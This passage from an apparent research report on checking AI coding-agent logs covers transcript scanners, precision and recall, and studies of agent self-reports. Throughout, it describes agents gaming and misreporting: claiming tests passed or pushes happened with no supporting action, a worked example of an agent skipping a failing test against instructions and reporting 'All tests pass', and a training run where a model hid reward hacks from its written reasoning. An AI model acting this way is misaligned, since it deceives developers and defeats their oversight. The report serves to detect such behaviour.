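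They built it with Inspect Scout, an open-source program for searching logs. UK AISI worked on the program with the software group Meridian Labs, according to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. It comes with ready-made scanners for refusals, calls to tools that don't exist, and signs that a model knows it is being tested. Users can search for text patterns or write a question for a model to answer, limit the search to certain tasks or types of message, and compare the answers with human labels, according to the documentation for Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*. The program also reads logs from other sources, including Claude Code.

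Dubois and colleagues first ran their scanner on ten transcripts, then on ten more. In this trial, the model sometimes carried on with the cybersecurity puzzle instead of classifying the attempt. They fixed this by stating more clearly in the prompt that the transcript was to be graded. Testing a new scanner on a few runs takes little effort and catches faults that would otherwise spoil thousands of answers.

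A rubric is the set of instructions that defines each category. Kirgis and colleagues suggest starting with a general question, reading examples to find confusing cases, and turning the question into a set of conditions. To find faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline, they had a model first rule out, in order, that the run had passed, that the agent had clearly broken the airline's policy, and that the agent had ignored the customer's main request. The model could then label the task faulty only if it identified a specific fault, such as an answer key that contradicted the policy.

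Dubois and colleagues recommend asking the scanner for an explanation before its verdict, along with the passages that support it, because scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. Line numbers for those passages also save the reviewer from searching a long log. They also suggest an "other" category for behaviour that nobody anticipated.

It is less clear how much text to give the model at once. UK AISI's researchers began with whole transcripts but got more reliable results when they gave the model, GPT-4.1, one message at a time. GPT-4.1 is an older model, and newer ones may handle long transcripts better. However, a model that sees one message at a time can miss behaviour that only shows across several. A single message can show that an agent refused but not that it later complied, and no single message in the date-parser log shows that the agent broke an instruction.

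Model scans also cost money. UK AISI paid about £30 to check 90 failed runs for one statement. At that rate, checking all 6,390 runs would have cost about £2,100 per statement, though successful runs are shorter and so cheaper to check. The team scanned only a subset, and its methods disagreed about B5, one of the newest models. A keyword search found a standard refusal sentence in 10% of B5's transcripts, while the model scans, which covered ten unsolved and ten solved tasks, flagged almost nothing. Chance could explain the difference, since a behaviour that occurs in 10% of runs will be absent from ten random runs about 35% of the time.

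The exact refusal rates are also somewhat uncertain because two accounts of the same study disagree. The full account gives a 10% refusal rate and a 30% rate of policy warnings for B5, but UK AISI's shorter account, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, attributes the two figures to two different agents.

### How much reading a scanner creates

Even a good scanner can produce a long list of runs for somebody to check. Suppose a team has 10,000 runs, 20 of which are bad. A scanner with 90% recall flags 18 of the bad runs. If its false-alarm rate is 2%, it also flags about 200 of the 9,980 harmless runs.

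| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless runs | 200 | 9,780 | 9,980 |
| Total | 218 | 9,782 | 10,000 |

Checking the 218 runs at 20 minutes each would take one person about 73 hours, or nearly two working weeks. That is only enough time to read the flagged passage and its surroundings in each run. Only 18 of the 218 are real cases, a precision of 8%, so reviewers will dismiss about eleven false alarms for every real case. This is still far better than spending 20 minutes on every run, which would take 3,300 hours. But these are the conditions in which people stop looking carefully, and a tired reviewer may dismiss a real case along with the false ones.

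False alarms cause nearly all of this work. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would leave about 38 flags, which would take 13 hours to check. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would add only two flags. A team looking for rare, serious acts should therefore be reluctant to give up recall to save time, and should first try to remove the most common type of false alarm. If half of the false alarms come from runs in which the developer had asked for new tests, adding a sentence to the rubric may be enough to prevent them.

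The number of flags is also a poor estimate of how common the behaviour is. In this example, 2.2% of runs are flagged but only 0.2% are bad, so treating the scanner's flag rate as the rate of bad runs would overstate the problem by a factor of eleven.

Large companies often run a simple search first, then a more thorough one on the results. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A text search for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, narrowed these to 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then read. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. People could not have read all 9.2 million transcripts, because at 20 minutes each that would take about three million hours.

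Combining searches this way reduces recall, because both have to catch a bad run. If each catches 90% of the bad runs that reach it, the pair catches 81%. The first search should therefore be very broad, as Anthropic's was, since the runs it leaves out never reach the model.

Continuous monitoring may produce a manageable number of alerts. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it had monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months, according to the technology news site IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 alerts would take about 330 hours to review, or roughly 15 hours a week over the five months.

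That is at most about one moderate alert for every 10,000 runs, compared with 218 in the example above. The figures don't give the monitor's precision, because they don't show how many alerts were real problems. They also reveal little about its recall. OpenAI said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, but employees can report only the problems they notice, which are probably easier to detect than the ones they miss.

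### Checking the scanner

To measure a scanner's precision and recall, people have to label some runs themselves and compare their labels with the scanner's output. Dubois and colleagues checked their refusal scanner against 400 labelled runs. It scored 0.998 for detecting whether the agent refused, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when both are perfect. It chose the right one of the four categories 99.0% of the time, equivalent to four mistakes in 400 runs.

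These results are impressive, but they come from a worked example, not a careful experiment. One researcher labelled the transcripts, on the grounds that refusal is fairly objective. The guide names GPT-5 as the model behind the scanner but gives the scores for Claude Sonnet 4. It also describes the labelled set as 25% of the data, although the 400 labelled transcripts are nearly a third of the 1,247 in the database.

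While reviewing these near-perfect results, the researchers also noticed that some agents had abandoned the task by claiming that it was unsolvable or that the environment was broken. The rubric's definition of an indirect refusal did not clearly cover this, so they added it and reran the scanner on the same labelled runs. A scanner can score highly by applying a definition in the same way as the labeller, even if the definition isn't the right one.

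Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing the final rubric on runs that weren't used to improve it. Otherwise the score partly reflects how well the rubric fits the runs it was adjusted on. Their own results were much weaker, on a question that calls for more judgement. They treated their manual list of 25 faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline as correct and compared three other reviews of the same 50 tasks against it.

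| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
| A separate human team, at Amazon | 24 | 83% | 80% |

The models found nearly all the faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones. The two human teams disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks, so some of the models' apparent errors may be on tasks that people could reasonably judge either way. For such cases, Dubois and colleagues advise having several people label each run and measuring how often they agree.

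They also say that labellers should ideally be blind to the scanner's answers and to the result the researchers hope for. Someone who has just read a model's confident explanation of why a task is faulty will find it harder to disagree. Kirgis and colleagues checked the tasks by hand after their models had produced an initial list, which may have made the models look somewhat more accurate than they are.

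A scanner's precision also depends on the proportion of bad runs in the labelled set. Half of the airline tasks were faulty, so GPT-5 had a precision of 66% even though it wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 48%. A scanner with that false-alarm rate would flag about 4,800 harmless runs among the 10,000 in the earlier example. The much better scanner in that example had a precision of only 8%, but on a set of 100 bad runs and 100 harmless ones, its precision would be 98%, because it would flag 90 of the bad runs and 2 of the harmless ones. A balanced set is suitable for measuring recall and the false-alarm rate, but a team has to recalculate precision for the proportion of bad runs it expects in practice.

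Checking only the flagged runs doesn't measure recall, because any missed cases are among the unflagged runs. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend reading a sample of those too. This will expose a scanner that misses a common behaviour, but it is a weak test when the behaviour is rare. Suppose reviewers read 300 of the 9,782 unflagged runs and find nothing. By the rule of three (three divided by the sample size), up to about 1% of the unflagged runs, or almost 100, could still be bad. The scanner caught 18, so its recall could be anywhere from about 15% to 100%.

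Reviewers can get better evidence on rare behaviour by concentrating on unflagged runs where the scanner had low confidence or another method gave a different result. Dubois and colleagues also suggest running a broader scanner and labelling the runs it flags. For example, a team looking for agents that cheat by searching the web could first flag every run with any internet use. If there are still too few real cases, the team can write artificial ones, although these may be easier for a scanner to detect than real cases.

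Past incidents are also useful test cases. Anthropic's wide search found all four of its known incidents, which is reassuring, but a search that finds only half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also similar, since they all occurred in tests built by the same outside company. Anthropic later tried a set of newer monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. They would have missed the most serious one because they treated as true the model's written statement that its surroundings were simulated.

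Kirgis and colleagues describe a quick way to check a scanner without extra labels, by counting how often it flags successful and failed runs. If a scanner for the causes of failure flags more successes than failures, the rubric or the benchmark is probably flawed. The counts also help to interpret the results. For example, cheating that occurs almost entirely in failed runs has not inflated the score much, though it may still matter for safety.

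A team that changes the scanner's model has to validate the scanner again, because models interpret the same rubric differently. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed about ten of the 50 airline tasks despite having identical instructions. A change to the agent's model is also a good reason to repeat the validation. Dubois and colleagues' keywords failed partly because different generations of models refuse in different words, and a model scanner whose examples all come from older agents could have a similar weakness.

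## What the agent's own account leaves out

Reviewers usually read the agent's closing message first, and sometimes they read nothing else. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that these self-reports refer to about one in eleven of the agent's actions. They studied 5,851 sessions, containing 355,942 tool calls, from SWE-chat, a public collection of recordings from developers using coding agents on their own projects. The low figure mostly reflects how short the reports are. It is more serious when a report omits or misstates one of the few facts that would change a reviewer's decision, but such cases are harder to count.

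### How many actions a report mentions

The researchers had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each self-report into claims. Of the 20,641 claims it found, 63% were about an action, such as editing a file, and 32% were about an outcome, such as "the bug is fixed". The rest were about things the agent had not done.

They then looked for an action in the log to match each claim. If a claim named a file or command, a fixed rule matched it to the first log entry that contained the name. A model judge dealt with nearly all the claims that the rules could not place. Omission is the share of actions left without a match:

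omission = 1 − (actions that match a claim ÷ all actions in the log)

In the date-parser run, "Fixed the date parser" matches one of the edits, and "All tests pass" matches the last test run. Two of the twelve events have a match, so omission is 1 − 2/12, or about 0.83.

Omission averaged 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions for which the researchers could calculate it, with a median of 0.949. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. Each claim can match at most one action, so omission in such a session can't fall below 1 − 4/59, or about 0.93, even if every claim is true and refers to a different action. A session of that size would score the median of 0.949 if three of the four claims matched an action. Most reports therefore do about as well as their length allows. The average is slightly lower than 0.93 because four claims cover more of a short log.

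Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that a report of every action would be as long as the log, but they argue that how much a report leaves out still matters. Nobody can reconstruct a session from its report, although a reviewer who wanted every action would read the log instead.

The researchers counted only the last message of each session as the self-report. This also raises the omission score, because developers often make several requests in one session and get a reply to each. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of five developer messages in sessions with Claude Code, the agent used in 83% of the SWE-chat sessions. If an agent takes twelve actions for each of five requests and describes them all in its replies, the last reply covers only 12 of the 60 actions. Omission is then 0.8, even though the developer has received a complete account.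 The measure is better suited to a run with one instruction and one final message.

Omission also gives every action the same weight. If the date-parser agent had added "I skipped one failing test", its report would have matched three events instead of two, and omission would have fallen from 0.83 to 0.75. Adding "I read the parser first" instead would have lowered omission by the same amount, although only the sentence about the skipped test would lead a developer to reject work they might otherwise have accepted.

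This may explain why omission is a poor guide to which sessions went wrong. After adjusting for session length and the numbers of actions and claims, omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written. Developers change code for many reasons, so later edits are a rough sign of trouble, but a useful measure of missing information should probably have shown a larger difference.

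### How much a reader can reconstruct

The second measure, recoverability, is meant to show what a reader could work out from the report. The researchers gave a model only the self-report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, without guessing at steps a competent agent would probably have taken. The six types were reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, managing tasks or other agents, and everything else. They scored the list against the log using F1.

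Recoverability, measured as an F1 score, averaged 0.202 over 5,289 sessions, with a median of 0.143. A list with no mistakes would score 0.202 if it covered only about 11% of the actions, so the average does not mean that about a fifth of the log was recovered, which is how Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe it.

The length of the report limits this measure too. A report that correctly lists four actions from a log of 59 has a precision of 100% and a recall of 7%, which gives an F1 of 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59), or 0.13. The median report scored slightly more than that. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers rejected a similar formula for another measure because it could not exceed roughly 0.13 for reports and logs of these lengths.

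The score also counts knowledge of little use to a reviewer. The date-parser report implies one piece of writing and one command, which gives a recoverability of 0.29. A reader who correctly inferred all four pieces of writing would score much higher, but still wouldn't know that one of them was a forbidden edit to a test.

Xu and colleagues tested whether a model could recover the facts about a task from the agent's reports, and it recovered about half of them. This test is closer to what a reviewer needs. The two results are compatible, because a short message can state most of what matters about a task while mentioning very few of the steps.

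### Claims with no action behind them

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also read some of the claims alongside the logs. One agent reported "All tests pass," but it never ran the tests. Its log contained twelve actions, and the only commands it ran were text searches through the test files. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log contained no push, only file reads, three edits and commands that display the state of the local files. A third reported that it had created pull request 117, but it had only inspected the results of an automatic check and read some configuration files.

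Other claims were well supported. One agent reported that it had committed the result of a merge, and it had in fact run the merge, edited the conflicting files, and committed and pushed them.

The unsupported claims tended to follow two patterns. In some, the agent reported an outcome with no action in the log that would have produced it, as with the tests and the push. In others, it gave a number, such as "modified 39 files" or "added 62 new tests", that nobody could check against the few edits in the log. The researchers don't treat either pattern as pure fabrication, because the agent may have believed it had reached the state it described.

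An unsupported claim may still be true. A developer might have run the tests and told the agent the result, or the agent might have run them in an earlier session. The reviewer can conclude only that this log does not contain the evidence. For a claim about tests, that is usually enough reason to run them again.

The date-parser report is harder to catch than any of these because the agent did run the tests and the output showed no failures. A reviewer who only checks that a test command appears in the log would accept "All tests pass."

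### A lenient model judge

The model judge classified 35.3% of claims in the whole collection as unsupported, but the researchers drew no conclusion from this figure because the judge did badly in a check against human coding. For the check, they hid the judge's verdicts on 99 claims and decided by hand whether an action in the log supported each one.

| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported | Total |
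|---|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The judge marked 67% of the claims as supported, compared with 36% in the human coding. It caught 26 of the 63 claims marked unsupported in the human coding (41% recall). Of the claims the judge marked unsupported, 79% were also marked unsupported in the human coding. A reviewer could therefore use such a judge to find some claims worth checking, but could not assume that the remaining claims are supported.

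The two sets of verdicts agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 55.6%. This is only slightly better than chance, since verdicts assigned at random in the same proportions would agree about 45.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it is (55.6 − 45.5) ÷ (100 − 45.5), or 0.185.

These percentages don't apply to self-reports in general. The researchers chose the sample to include claims from each of the judge's verdict categories, so the share that the judge accepted partly reflects that choice. They also sampled only claims that the fixed rules had failed to match, which are probably the harder ones. The human coding is uncertain too. In an earlier attempt with a third option, "partial", 77% of the human verdicts were "partial", which suggests that many of the claims were neither clearly supported nor clearly unsupported.

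The judge accepted 37 claims that the human coding rejected, and rejected only 7 that the human coding accepted. A team that uses a model to check self-reports should therefore expect it to miss false claims, and should measure how many it misses on the team's own logs. The refusal scanner that Dubois and colleagues built did far better, but its task was easier, because agents often refuse in plain words. Checking a claim like "the bug is fixed" requires detecting that something is missing from the log.

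### Reports that drift towards the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether agents that abandon a plan tend to write reports that resemble the plan more than the work they did. They reduced each session's plan, log and report to sequences of the same six types of action, then compared the sequences by their longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of actions that two sequences share in the same order, with or without other actions in between.

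Divergence is the share of the plan that is missing from this common series:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ length of plan

It is 0 if every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, and 1 if none does. The repair index measures whether the report fits the plan better than it fits the log:

repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] ÷ length of report

A positive value means the report is closer to the plan, and a negative value means it is closer to the log. In all the constructed cases below, the plan is "read the parser, edit it, run the tests" and the report mentions an edit and a test run.

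| Case | Log | Divergence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent follows the plan | Read, write, execute | 0 | 0 |
| Agent never runs the tests | Read, write | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| The date-parser run | All twelve events | 0 | 0 |

The index can detect false reports like the second case. The date-parser run gets the same scores as the honest one because editing the parser and editing the tests both count as "write".

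In the 2,646 sessions with a plan and a log, divergence averaged 0.357, and agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. Divergence is not a bad sign in itself, because agents often learn something partway through that makes the plan obsolete. It also did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, meaning no difference).

The repair index averaged 0.105 over 2,327 sessions, with a median of 0, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the index rose as the agent's work diverged from its plan (correlation 0.55), and this relationship barely changed when the researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences. They conclude that a report reflects the work when the agent follows its plan, but shifts towards the plan when the agent departs from it.

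The evidence for this is weaker than the correlation suggests, because both measures use the same plan and log. Between the first two rows of the table, only the log changes and the report stays the same, yet divergence and repair both go up. Even if agents always reported "edited the code and ran the tests", whatever they had planned or done, the two measures could still rise together.

Part of the pattern is also mathematically necessary. When divergence is 0, the log contains the whole plan in order. Anything the report shares with the plan must then also be in the log, so the repair index can't be positive, whatever the report contains. The researchers nonetheless took the negative median among these sessions as a sign that the reports track the work.

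The sessions with the highest divergence are better evidence. The index doesn't have to be positive there, and a report that described only the actions in the log could not score above 0. The researchers found that scores in this group shifted upwards, with most reports closer to the abandoned plan. Some of the shift may come from how they assigned the types, though. They classified plans and reports by their wording, but tool calls by the tool and command. If an agent planned to "check the tests", ran a command to do it and reported that it had "checked the tests", the two phrases would get the same label, but the command might get a different one.

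The model that extracted the plans also made mistakes. In a check of 50 passages, 33 of the 171 steps it listed were not in the text. Some agents probably do report planned work they never did, but it isn't clear how often. A reviewer can catch this by checking each planned step against the log. Doing so matters most for the developers described earlier who judge the work by the plan, because a report that repeats the plan will seem to confirm that the work went as expected.

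### Descriptions of code changes

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the agent's description with the changed code in 23,247 pull requests from five agents. Their program gave each request a score between 0 and 1 based on three signs, with the second counting for 40% and the others for 30% each:

- whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code
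- whether the kinds of file it mentions, such as tests, are among the changed files
- whether its wording fits the type of task

They classed a request as highly inconsistent if it scored below 0.61, and found 406, or 1.7% of the total. This rate is uncertain because the program is a crude detector. On 600 requests that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, it caught 23 of the 42 clearly misleading descriptions (55%), and 74% of the descriptions it flagged were clearly misleading. They had also used labelled requests to choose the threshold, so the program may do worse on other requests.

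The program would probably miss the date-parser case. The agent changed a test file, which was forbidden, but the edit would improve the score because the description "Fixed the date parser. All tests pass" mentions tests.

The researchers classified by hand the faults in 432 pull request descriptions that were partly or clearly inconsistent with the code. Of these descriptions, 45.4% claimed changes that were not there, 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were generic or unfinished text. The researchers picked many of the 432 because the program had flagged them, so the mix of faults partly reflects what the program can detect. It looks for mentions of files that the agent did not change, which makes it better at finding false claims than omissions.

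Some of the false claims may be plans that the agent wrote before starting the work and then didn't carry out. GitHub Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 highly inconsistent pull requests, and Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A reviewer can catch an abandoned plan in seconds by opening the changed code.

Reviewers seem to catch many of these cases, or at least reject the work for some reason. Projects accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent requests, compared with 80.0% of the others. Much of this gap comes from Copilot, as projects accepted only 3.4% of its inconsistent requests. Without Copilot, the rates are about 62% and 82%. The association remained after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but it doesn't show that the description caused the rejection, since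 unfinished work is also a good reason to reject a request.

Most descriptions are broadly accurate. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compared the meaning of agents' descriptions with the changes themselves and found consistently high similarity. This suggests that agents rarely describe work that is entirely absent, but it is weak evidence about what they omit. If the description of the date-parser change left out the skipped test, it would still be very similar to the code, because most of the change was to the parser.

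Neither method can check actions that don't change the code, such as running a test command. The only evidence for a claim that all tests pass is in the log or in the results of a new test run.

### False reports that developers notice

Tang and colleagues looked for false reports in conversations between developers and agents. They collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects and used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. A second pass by the model removed almost half of the candidates, leaving 16,118. Two people checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine.

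Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of these episodes, or about 3,640, roughly one for every six sessions. Typically, the agent said that a feature worked and the developer replied that it still failed. In other cases, the agent claimed that an upload, test or deployment had succeeded, and the next message showed that it had not.

In 27.56% of the false reports, the agent had also violated an explicit instruction. The date-parser run is one of these. In such cases, the developer set a condition and the agent falsely reported that the work met it.

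The study includes only problems that a developer noticed and mentioned. If the date-parser developer had read "All tests pass" and merged the code, the study would not have included the episode. It also misses cases where a developer silently fixes the code or gives up on the agent. The number of false reports that reach developers is therefore higher than the number in the study, but nobody knows by how much. The 22.58% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often self-reports are false.

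The study is not fully independent of the one by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, because 5,785 of its sessions also come from SWE-chat. But their methods differ enough for the two studies to be useful together. One compares reports with tool calls, and the other relies on a developer who has tried the result. A developer can discover that a button doesn't work even if the log contains a successful test run.

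Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers' objections became less frequent overall, but the share that involved false reports rose. That share can rise even while the number of false reports falls, if other faults decline faster. Sessions with command-line agents also became more common towards the end of the period, and false reports made up 26.66% of the episodes with these agents, compared with 20.36% for agents built into a code editor. The share still rose within each kind of agent, but neither rise was statistically significant.

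### Written reasoning is also an account

A reviewer who distrusts the closing message may turn to the reasoning the model wrote before each action. This can reveal much more, since a model may openly discuss a shortcut there that it never mentions to the user. But the model also writes the reasoning, and training can change what the reasoning includes.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any model Google released, in which this happened. A penalty for reward hacks had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can improve its score under such a penalty by hacking less or by leaving the hacks out of its reasoning.

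*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes the results. The use of terms related to hacking in the model's reasoning fell by 61% during training. Someone who searched for those terms would have thought that the model was cheating less, but features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model went on mentioning its hacks at roughly the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

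The model's reasoning remained useful to a reviewer even at the end of the run, because it still mentioned almost two-thirds of the hacks. But about one hack in nine went unmentioned even before the penalty had taken effect. Finding no shortcut in the reasoning is therefore weaker evidence than finding one, and a reviewer can't tell from the log how the developer trained the model.

The run was small, so the exact figures may not apply to other models. Google is not the only company to have made this mistake. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research criticises similar incidents at Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, or written reasoning). It warns that the effects could outlast the original mistake if a company uses the affected model's reasoning to start training a later one.

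Some models also have considerable control over their written reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark for this ability, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark did not exist yet. A reviewer therefore shouldn't assume that written reasoning is an involuntary record of how the model reached its decision, though the ability to control it doesn't show that a model uses it to hide anything.

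Misleading reasoning is a particular problem for judging intent. Redwood Research points out that people may see bad behaviour and wrongly conclude that it was unintentional. Suppose the date-parser agent had written "this test is out of date" just before adding the skip mark. The edit would look like an honest mistake, and the developer might respond by clarifying the instructions instead of restricting the agent's access to the tests. To check the explanation, the developer would have to compare the test with what the parser is supposed to do.

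## Writing a summary that can be checked against the log

A reviewer who can't rely on the agent's closing message or its written reasoning can have a program or another model summarise the log. This summary may also be wrong, and someone who reads it instead of the log can't easily tell. The summary is much safer to use if every statement cites the log events it is based on, because the reviewer can then check the few statements that would change the decision.

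### Choices in the design

A prose summary is quick to read and shows how events connect, as in "the agent skipped the test after failing to fix it". But a single sentence can mix several events with an interpretation, and the prose doesn't show where the writer left something out. A summary can instead list separate items extracted from the log, such as a command, a test result or a quoted sentence. These are easier to compare with the log, but readers have to work out how they fit together.

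*HANSEL* (2026) describes an extractive tool for agents that browse the web. A language model picks out the pages and passages that support the agent's answer, and the tool rebuilds those pages with the passages highlighted in red. Because readers see each passage in context, they might notice, for example, that a price belongs to a different product. But if the model picks the wrong passage, the highlighting draws attention away from the right one.

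Many designs fall in between and have a model fill in fixed fields. The prompt in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) has four: the goal of the task, the context the agent explored, the edits it made and an overview of its path. The model must also describe observable actions without inferring whether they were correct. A complete list of edits to the date-parser project would include the skip mark, but none of the four fields covers test results. These fields may be enough for the paper's purpose of estimating benchmark scores from a subset of tasks, but a reviewer needs different ones.

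The designer must also decide how much of the log the model reads at once. A model that reads everything in one pass can connect an instruction at the start to an edit much later, but in a long task most of the text is irrelevant to any given failure, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). Splitting the log into chunks lets the model give each part more attention, but it loses context from the rest of the log. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which describes a self-improving cybersecurity agent, handles this by giving the summarising model one segment at a time, along with a summary of the earlier steps. Its prompt requires an entry for every step and forbids the model to call a phase complete unless the agent explicitly verified it.

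Mistakes in the earlier summary carry over into later chunks. If the summary of the first part of the date-parser run left out the instruction not to change the tests, the test-file edit in event 8 would look ordinary to the model processing it. Repeating the developer's instructions word for word with every chunk prevents this and adds little text.

A summary in the order of events is simple to produce and helps a reader trace a fault to its cause. A reviewer with a decision to make can usually read answers to specific questions more quickly, but the answers are useful only if the questions are the right ones. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an AI researcher returning to an overnight run in which the agent processed more than 120 papers, ran 46 experiments and produced 166 reports. The agent also adopted a scoring threshold that discarded partially correct answers,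 and a researcher who doesn't know about the threshold won't ask about it.

Their program, Atlas, therefore displays the run as a tree of decisions, including the options the agent ruled out, and links each decision to the papers or results it led to. In a study with 14 researchers, participants said this made the agent's decisions clearer than a standard chat workspace did. For a routine review, a simpler compromise is to answer a fixed set of questions first, then list any other change the agent made.

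How much detail to include depends on what the reader will do with the summary. At the reading speed used earlier, 300 words take a little over a minute and 3,000 words nearly 13. Detail matters most for actions that change something. "The agent read the parser six times" leaves out almost nothing useful, but "the agent edited three files" could hide a forbidden edit to a test. *GenMem* (2026), which turns past runs into reusable lessons for agents, specifies a numbered list of steps and, in a separate field, the steps that most affected the final answer. A hurried reader can start with the important steps and still have the full list.

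### Estes and colleagues' method

Estes and colleagues propose a way to extract evidence from a coding agent's log mostly or entirely without a model. A program first numbers the steps and uses fixed rules to sort them into file views, searches, shell commands, edits, reverted edits, test runs and the closing message. It also records exit codes and the names of failing tests.

Other rules collect the events relevant to eleven things reviewers want to know. Seven of these, including why the author made a change and whether it was necessary, come from Pascarella and colleagues' study of 900 code review discussions. Estes and colleagues added four that matter more when an agent wrote the code: the evidence that the change works, its effects elsewhere, whether the description matches the code, and which agent and model produced it. The table applies some of these rules to the date-parser run.

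| Reviewer's question | What the rules collect | Date-parser run |
|---|---|---|
| Was the change necessary? | Any failure before the first edit | 2 tests failed (event 3) |
| Why did the agent make each edit? | Its stated reasons before the edit | Any comments before events 4, 6 and 8 |
| What else might the change affect? | Searches for uses of the edited code, and how many results the agent opened | One search (event 2), no results opened |
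| Does the change work? | Checks after the last edit, their authors and outcomes, and any changes to a check between runs | Test run (event 9), the agent's own script (event 11), changed test (event 8) |
| Is the final message accurate? | Recorded events that match its claims | "All tests pass" against event 9 |

Each item in the summary cites the steps it came from, and a checker confirms that these steps exist and contain the quoted text, command or file path. The summary labels the agent's reasons, such as "this test is out of date", as the agent's own explanation rather than established fact. It also labels each check as either part of the project or from a script the agent wrote.

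The summary should leave out anything the diff already shows and be short enough to read beside it. Someone has to remove passwords, internal addresses and other private details before posting the summary on a pull request. Citations to the log don't help with this and may lead a reader to the private text.

The log directly shows which agent and model wrote the code, but it can't show whether the reviewer needs specialist knowledge. For the other nine questions, Estes and colleagues say the log gives only partial evidence, which the reviewer still has to interpret.

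The exact wording of the rules matters a lot. A program that records exit codes and failing tests but not skipped tests would find that "All tests pass" matches event 9 of the date-parser run. A rule that lists checks run after the last edit would leave out event 7, the only complete test of the final parser, because the agent edited the test file at event 8. A better rule would list checks run after the last edit to the parser itself. The rule about changed checks would still reveal the skip mark, which is a good reason to have several overlapping rules.

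Rules can also fail when the log format changes. Some agents edit files with a dedicated tool and others use shell commands, so a program that recognises only the tool will miss some edits. Wang and colleagues also note in their survey that logs with the same structure do not necessarily mean the same thing. A team can catch missed edits by comparing the program's list with the diff, since every changed file should have at least one recorded edit. This won't reveal a file that the agent changed and later restored.

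Estes and colleagues have not yet tested the method on reviewers. They plan to show reviewers the diff alone, the raw log or the extracted evidence, and mainly measure how often the reviewers approve incorrect changes. For now, the support for the method comes from research into what reviewers ask and one worked example.

Even if a checker confirms every citation in a summary, the conclusions drawn from the cited events may be wrong. For example, a summary might say "The parser works correctly (event 11)", where event 11 records a check that passed. To accept that conclusion, the reviewer would also have to know what the check tested.

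### Two summaries of the date-parser run

A fluent but poor summary of the run might read:

> The agent traced two failing tests to the parsing code. It fixed the problem in two edits, ran the full set of tests with no failures, and confirmed the result with a separate script. It then removed its temporary file.

Nearly every clause in the summary refers to a real event, and a program that checked only whether those events exist would accept the whole paragraph. The summary correctly reports no failures at event 9, but it leaves out event 8, which changes the meaning of that result, and it presents the agent's own script as independent confirmation. It also claims that the agent traced the failures to their cause, when the log shows only that the agent read and edited the code.

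A better summary gives each finding its own evidence:

| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent broke the instruction not to change the tests. | Developer's request; skip mark added at event 8 |
| The last complete test of the current parser had one failure. | Last parser edit at event 6; "1 fails" at event 7 |
| The later test result excludes the failing test. | "41 pass, 1 skipped" at event 9 |
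| The only other check was a script the agent wrote and deleted. | Events 10 to 12; the script's text is in event 10 |
| The final message does not mention the skipped test. | "All tests pass" |
| Unknown: whether the skipped test is correct, and whether the change affects other code. | No check of the test against a specification; no search results opened after event 2 |

This version takes perhaps half a minute to read. It begins with the finding most likely to change the decision, and a reviewer who doubts that finding needs to check only the request and one edit. It also includes a note on what a reviewer can't determine from the log.

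The better summary still contains inferences, such as that the agent broke an instruction. No single event shows this, and a reader given only a list of the twelve events would have to notice it themselves. But the table puts each inference next to the facts it depends on, which the weaker summary does not do.

### A test of finding what matters

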